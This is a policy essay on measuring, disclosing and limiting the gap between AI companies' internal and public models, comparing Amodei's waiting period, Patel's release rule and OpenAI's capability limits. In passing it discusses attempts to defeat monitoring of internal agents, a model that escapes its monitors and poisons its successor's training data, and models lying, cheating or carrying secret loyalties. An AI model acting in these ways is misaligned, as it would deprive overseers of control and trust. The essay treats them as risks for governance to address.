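In the capabilities category, companies would explain how their internal models relate to their public ones, how the internal models score on a few public benchmarks relevant to AI research, and where they are well ahead of public models. Companies would also report how much of their internal computing these models use. The usage category covers what tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how often an expert reviews changes to the systems that train new models. These answers would help a regulator tell a shelved prototype from a model that is speeding up the company's research.

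The safety category covers monitoring, attempts to defeat that monitoring, and tests for misaligned behaviour. Outsiders would learn little about the gap from it, but they would learn whether a company is as cautious with its own staff as with its customers. The governance category is more relevant because it includes the approximate number of employees who can use each model and how senior they are. Charnock and colleagues think this would help outsiders judge how concentrated control over the models is.

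A company that answered every question would fill in much of the six-field form, but not the date of first use or the release plans. The researchers considered asking how long each model had been in use, but decided this mattered less than what the models do and how the company monitors them. That is reasonable for preventing accidents, since a dangerous model can do harm on its first day, but the missing date makes the gap much harder to measure.

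Charnock and colleagues also chose four disclosures for companies to put first. Three concern monitoring, safeguards and human review. The fourth is how internal models' capabilities "broadly" differ from those of public models. This is the closest any of these proposals comes to having companies disclose the gap. But a company could answer that its internal model is "somewhat better at coding", which isn't enough to calculate the gap. The answer would be much more useful if it had to include both models' scores on the same test.

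They argue that the leading companies' own policies may already require them to answer this question. Anthropic has said its risk reports will cover internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public models, and OpenAI's policy applies to internal agents that substantially extend what AI can do.

Reports would be due every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. At the current pace, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.8 in 90 days, so reports triggered by change matter more than the regular ones. Charnock and colleagues mention a proposal to require an update whenever a change undermines the company's previous argument that its internal use is safe. This would catch many large jumps in ability, but it could miss a model that was much better at political strategy, because the company's safety argument might not have covered politics.

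Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose sharing the most sensitive information about internal deployment with selected outsiders, especially governments, rather than publishing all of it. They also want oversight bodies inside companies to decide who may use the strongest systems and for what. Forethought recommends that AI projects be more transparent about what their models can do and how the projects use them. It also points out that a head of state could be the person trying to seize power, so informing one government office isn't enough. The information needs to reach people who don't answer to that leader, such as legislators and independent auditors.

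### What companies share voluntarily

Some companies already disclose more than the law requires. In August, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which it was using but didn't plan to release. The disclosure covered several of the six facts, at least roughly. Readers could see a gap but could not calculate its size. Anthropic could also say less next time.

Companies also tend to publish such details when they have a reason to. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic released benchmark results for Mythos Preview although the public couldn't use it. Anthropic also reported that its staff became, on average, about four times as productive with the model. Both disclosures helped explain why Anthropic was restricting the model. A company that wanted to keep quiet about a strong model would have no such reason to publish.

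Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems, can learn much more, depending on their assignment. David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This was valuable for safety but wasn't meant to measure the gap. METR's exercise in early 2026 came much closer to measuring it, because its staff could test internal models from four companies. If the same evaluators returned every few months and ran a fixed set of tests on internal and public models, they could calculate the gap directly, though companies would still have to agree to let them publish it.

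The newest voluntary arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord calls for four layers of control over the most advanced models. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

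The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and the terms Mascellino describes don't require developers to publish anything. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

A board committee could still use the accord to measure its own company's gap, since the company has to monitor capabilities before and after release. Directors would only need to ask for the public model's scores alongside the internal model's. They couldn't calculate the gap for the whole field without their competitors' results. An outside auditor could calculate it if all five signatories that build frontier models hired the same auditor and let it compare their results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety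 standards, and those meetings would be a natural place to choose common tests.

### The case for keeping reports confidential

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. If a company reported that an internal model came from a new pretraining run, competitors would learn about a product months early. Figures on computing could reveal a company's research strategy. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving such details to regulators and auditors first, and publishing some of them after a short delay. Kwon and Casper add that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle commercial secrets, although doing so requires secure facilities and expert staff.

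Theft is a more serious concern, because an internal model may be worth more to a thief than any model on sale. If a regulator announced that one company was far ahead, hackers would know which one to target. Companies may also be poorly prepared to prevent theft. Kwon and Casper argue that competition discourages costly protections, such as keeping a model on computers with no internet connection. However, the best-equipped foreign intelligence services probably already have a fair idea of who is ahead, so secrecy would mostly keep the information from less capable thieves.

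Publishing the gap could also make companies race. Charnock and colleagues worry that if a company moved much more of its computing to internal research, competitors who found out might feel forced to do the same. A published gap might put similar pressure on companies that were behind. But secrecy doesn't prevent racing either, because a company that knows nothing about its competitors' internal models may assume the worst and hurry anyway.

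Confidential reporting can make companies more candid. If they have to publish everything they find, they may avoid looking closely at their own practices. This argument is strong for reports on safety failures but weaker for test scores, because a company that has to run a fixed set of tests on its models every three months can't avoid a bad result by not testing.

### The case for publishing

The main danger with confidential reports is that no one acts on them. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review reports of critical safety incidents, but not summaries about internal use. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries. The law lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but doesn't mention sharing the summaries. New York's law lets its office share such summaries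 with other government bodies.

California's own reporting won't supply this missing information. According to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature every year from 1 January 2027, but only about critical safety incidents. A company could widen its lead for years without having such an incident.

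Companies might also gain too much influence over the regulator. Officials who depend on a company's staff to explain its models may come to see the risks as the company does, and some may hope to work there later. New York will charge developers for the cost of running its office. That is a reason to let people outside the office see some of the results, though other industries pay for their regulators too.

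Confidential reporting could even concentrate power further. If only the executive branch knew which company had the strongest internal model, officials could pressure that company for exclusive access, and nobody else would know what they had gained. The White House has already influenced who could use Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol. Sending the same report to an independent auditor and to legislators from both parties would reduce this danger but would also make leaks more likely.

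### Delayed, banded and industry-wide figures

Regulators could publish useful information without revealing everything, for example by delaying the exact figures. At the current pace of progress, competitors would learn little about a company's latest models from six-month-old scores. Researchers could still use those scores to check the regulator's work and see whether the gap was growing, but six months is too long to wait for a warning.

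The regulator could immediately publish an industry-wide figure without naming the leading company, but competitors could still estimate how advanced the leader's model is. Suppose Company B's internal model has a time horizon of 30 hours and the best public model has one of 27. If the regulator announces that the best internal model's time horizon is 1.5 times as long as the best public model's, B can work out that a competitor has reached about 40 hours. With so few companies at the frontier, B could probably guess which one.

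Publishing a range would protect the leader better. If the regulator announced only that the ratio was below 2, B would learn that no internal model had passed 54 hours, but not that anyone was ahead of it. The public would lose some detail but still learn when the gap moved into a higher range. A ratio close to a boundary might cross it by chance, so the regulator should retest the models before announcing a change.

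These methods work best together. The regulator could publish the industry-wide range every month and the exact scores, with company names, six months later. It should publish on fixed dates, so that people notice if a figure is missing. It could withhold scores for an especially dangerous ability for longer, but it should have to say so.

From January 2028, New York's law requires its office to send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report, which can include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as this doesn't compromise trade secrets or security. The report could probably include an industry-wide range. But the law doesn't require the office to publish the report, and at the current pace of progress an annual figure would be badly out of date for most of the year. The office would probably have to use its power to make rules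 if figures are to be published regularly.

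## Should the gap be limited as well as tracked?

Tracking the gap is useful only if someone acts on the results. If the gap crosses a threshold, a government could open an inquiry, make the company share its model with additional trusted outsiders, restrict the company's internal use of the model, or order the company to release it. No law yet ties any of these steps to the size of the gap. But at the end of November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits on frontier AI, and two days later Dwarkesh Patel proposed limiting the gap itself.

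### What could follow a warning

An inquiry should come first, because it takes little effort and can rule out false alarms such as a shelved prototype. The regulator would ask who uses the model, what they use it for and when the company plans to release it. It would have to work fast, since time horizons now grow by about 9% every two weeks. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a law requiring "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license. Those bodies could supply inspectors for the inquiry.

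Suppose the inquiry finds that a few people are making heavy use of a model far ahead of anything public. Giving independent auditors and security researchers access would leave the public as far behind as before, but the company would no longer be the only one able to use the model. Limits on internal use wouldn't shrink the lead either, but they could keep it from growing by barring the model from AI research, or make it harder to abuse by requiring a second person to approve any unmonitored session.

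Only release closes the gap, and it is the hardest step to undo. A company that switches off a public model can't take back the exploits users have already got from it. A large gap could therefore be enough to start an inquiry, but a regulator should also need evidence about how the company is using the model before ordering a release.

### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the overall pace of frontier development. Amodei thinks a full stop is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

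Under the speed limit, a company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Amodei reasons that AI companies have for years used models for mundane parts of this work, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without any human intervention or understanding. He uses the wait to draw a line between the two.

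Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It applies to each model that advances the frontier, and Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post about the essay, notes that safety and security work is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to competition and pressure from investors. Anthropic had listed on the stock market less than two weeks earlier.

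Critics say that either wait would gain very little time. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for Anthropic to lose control, in which case six 14-day waits would delay this by 84 days. The actual delay may be even shorter. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the waits to a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this model, 14-day waits delayed superintelligence by 37 days in total and 60-day waits by 126. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might give an extra year or two.

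Anthropic's 14-day rule would let a new model start work on its successor two weeks after training. The rule's omissions matter more for the gap than the length of the wait. During the wait, staff could use the model for anything except improving AI, and the company would never have to release it. Parekh reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of one model too, but under the 14-day rule a new model could be working on its successor while customers still had no release date.

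### Patel's release rule

Patel supports the waiting period but wants to add the condition that no model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. He would apply this to the whole industry. He expects it to help companies improve alignment, to alert the public and governments to what AI can do, to reduce racing, and to prevent an extreme concentration of power inside the leading company.

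An invented example shows the difference. A company finishes training Model Y on 1 March 2027. Y has a time horizon of 40 hours, while the best public model has a horizon of 20 hours. The company needs two months to prepare Y for customers. Once Y can help with research, the company takes six months to produce Model Z, which has a horizon of 80 hours. The company releases nothing unless a rule requires it to, and no competitor releases anything better.

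| | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Amodei's wait, at 90 days | Patel's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of Y ends | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March |
| Y becomes public | Never | Never | 1 May |
| Y may help build Z | 15 March | 30 May | 30 July |
| Z is ready | 15 September | 30 November | 30 January 2028 |
| Best public model when Z is ready | 20 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| Ratio of Z to the best public model | 4 | 4 | 2 |

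Amodei's 90 days delay the fourfold gap two and a half months longer than Anthropic's 14 days do, but don't reduce it. Patel's rule halves the gap, because the company has to release Y before using it for any research. If the company wants Z to help build the next model, it has to release Z as well.

A plain wait could narrow the gap indirectly. It slows progress inside the company, so each month of lag adds less to the gap, and a company that can't yet use a model for research has one more reason to sell it. But the company could still keep the model private.

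Patel's rule has two loopholes. It restricts which models may do AI research but not how many a company may hold back, so the company could build Z more slowly with the help of an older public model and then keep both Y and Z unreleased. The rule also doesn't restrict other internal uses, so an executive could use an unreleased model for political strategy indefinitely.

Patel deliberately makes a larger exception by letting companies release a version with safeguards. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for internal AI research only if Fable, the same model with stronger protections, was already public. He also thinks it might be sensible for public models to refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign adversaries couldn't use them to speed up their own work. The public would then have an equally good model for law, medicine or ordinary programming, but the gap in hacking and AI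 research could stay as wide as before. Outsiders would have a much better idea of how strong the company's model was, but they couldn't use it to keep up.

### Is a model too dangerous for the public too dangerous for research?

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly think their strongest models are already too dangerous to release. Patel replies that people who believe this should be even more worried about letting those models build their successors. He compares keeping the models in-house to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. A model that escaped its monitors in a data centre could poison the training data of its more capable successor. AdamYedidia, who says Patel's essay changed his mind substantially, summarises the argument as taking the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one.

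Patel is right when the danger comes from models that their own developers can't control. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and such a model is at least as dangerous in a research cluster as in public use.

The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from users. A perfectly obedient model might help a terrorist make a weapon if its filters failed, but be quite safe when a researcher uses it to speed up training code. A company knows its employees, can record what they do and can dismiss them, but its public filters have to withstand millions of strangers, some of whom will spend weeks trying to get past them.

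Patel claims that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model publicly are a subset of those it must solve before using the model for research. That isn't quite true, because resisting determined strangers is mostly a problem for the public version. He answers that a monitor too weak to detect a user making a bioweapon can't be trusted to detect rogue agents inside a data centre. This is a fair warning about bad monitors, but monitoring customers is different from monitoring internal agents. Filters for customers have to be fast and cheap to run, and they can't block many legitimate requests. Inside a company, staff can tolerate far more false alarms and can delay a suspicious action until somebody has checked it.

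Anthropic is pausing the release mostly because of users, until it has better filters against misuse. But Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed training its next model, partly to improve alignment. Patel's argument applies fully to the concern about alignment.

AdamYedidia isn't convinced that a public trial without complaints is strong evidence that a model is safe to use for building its successor. Customers would be using a filtered version, and if it refused to do frontier AI research, nobody outside the company would see how the model behaved when doing that work. Millions of users might still catch the model lying or cheating in ways its developer had missed. Problems found in ninety days of public use could therefore give a company a reason to keep a model out of research, but a lack of complaints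 shouldn't reassure it much.

### Other costs of requiring release

Patel's rule would put pressure on companies to release too early. His clock starts at release, so each extra week of safety testing delays work on the successor by a week. He says companies should take the time they need to make a model honest and build safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks, but his rule penalises those that do. Under Amodei's rule the clock starts when training ends, so a company can test during the wait without adding to the delay.

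A mixed rule would remove most of this pressure. Under it, a company could use a model for research once 90 days had passed since training and the public had been using it for at least 30 days. In the example, releasing Y on 30 April would allow research from 30 May, and releasing it sooner would not let research start any earlier. But the public trial would be shorter. Amodei also wants independent testers with the power to block a release, and they would help under any of these rules.

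Limiting the gap also raises the risk that models are copied or stolen. A competitor can ask a public model a huge number of questions and train a cheaper one on the answers, even if the public model refuses to help with frontier AI research. Serving the public also requires many more machines, some of them belonging to outside cloud companies, which gives thieves more places to try. Keeping a model internal doesn't guarantee its security, though. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems during its training delay.

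The rule also wouldn't bind every developer. An industry-wide US law would hold back all the leading American companies, which Amodei says are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Lotz. Parekh notes that Amodei also thinks these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. In the example, Patel's rule keeps Y out of research for five months. The company doesn't lose five months with every model, because its researchers keep working with the previous one.

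If a 60-day wait sets a leading company back about four months in total, as Gould and Bostock's result suggests, it could use up two-thirds of a six-month lead. Patel's longer wait would presumably use up more. Letting public models refuse AI research would protect some of that lead but would keep the research gap open. A rule that worked well among American companies could therefore still fail without some agreement with China.

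### Sharing access with several independent groups

Forethought recommends that AI developers share their capabilities with several independent stakeholders, so that no small group has powerful AI to itself. A company might give its best model to rival developers, the courts, auditors who report to the legislature and a few universities, each with enough computing power to use it properly.

Giving outside auditors and defenders access to the internal model would not change the capability gap, because the public would be as far behind as before. But the company's leaders would face several organisations with a model as capable as their own. Auditors could use it to look for secret loyalties in the company's next model, and defenders could use it to find the flaws an attacker would exploit. Far fewer outsiders would have access to the model than after a public release.

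Sharing access is a weaker check on a developer when the developer chooses the recipients. Anthropic selected the partners in Project Glasswing itself, and most of them were companies with their own systems to protect. An organisation that the developer can cut off at any time, or that depends on the developer for income, will be slow to challenge it. A law could instead name the kinds of organisation entitled to access and let an independent body admit them. The law should also allow these organisations to tell legislators what they find.

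Sharing would also do less than a release to inform voters, who learn about AI mainly by using it. And a few privileged organisations could come to prefer keeping the model to themselves. These are good reasons to use sharing mainly for abilities too dangerous to release, such as writing exploits, and to release the rest.

Some of Forethought's other recommendations cover internal uses that Patel's rule doesn't. Forethought wants AI systems to follow the law, and it wants those that do AI research to refuse to insert secret loyalties or get around security. It also wants security strong enough to keep even senior executives from accessing versions without guardrails. These measures would make it harder for an executive with an unreleased model to use it against political opponents. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many such protections on the way to seizing power, although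 a company can't remove government oversight by itself.

Sharing also suits governments better than a release rule does. A government that trained a model for secret work could hardly publish it, but it could give cleared auditors and legislators' own experts the same access as the agency that runs it.

### Why a limit on capability could leave the gap alone

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits of a different kind. Their two principles, quoted in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. *OpenAI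 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests perplexity as the common measure.

Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is a little harsh for a first proposal, and OpenAI says that it has already paused training and testing of its most capable models once, in September, and that this really set it back against competitors.

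Even a strict limit on how good models can be wouldn't determine who can use the best one. Suppose companies agree that no model may have a time horizon above 100 hours. One company has an internal model at exactly 100 hours, and the best public model is at 25. The company's staff can then use a model with four times the time horizon of any the public can use. The gap closes if the company releases its model, but otherwise it can last until competitors catch up. If the companies later raise the limit to 200 hours, insiders will probably have a 200-hour model before the public does.

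The required safeguards could widen the gap. A company might show that its monitoring was good enough for a few thousand employees but not for the public, and so pass a threshold internally without releasing anything. Amodei's fifth principle carries the same risk. Ortutay quotes him as wanting to block "the training or deployment of models" that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Blocking training would also restrict insiders, but blocking only deployment to customers would leave insiders with a model that nobody else could use. A limit set in perplexity would also miss any lead that came from later training.

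OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that commercial competition helps to prevent concentration of power. But several equally capable companies could still all keep their best models from the public. To limit the gap as well as track it, the agreement would need another threshold, measured from the best public model. If a company's internal model had more than twice that model's time horizon, the agreement might require the company to release a safe version or share the internal one with independent groups before training anything stronger.
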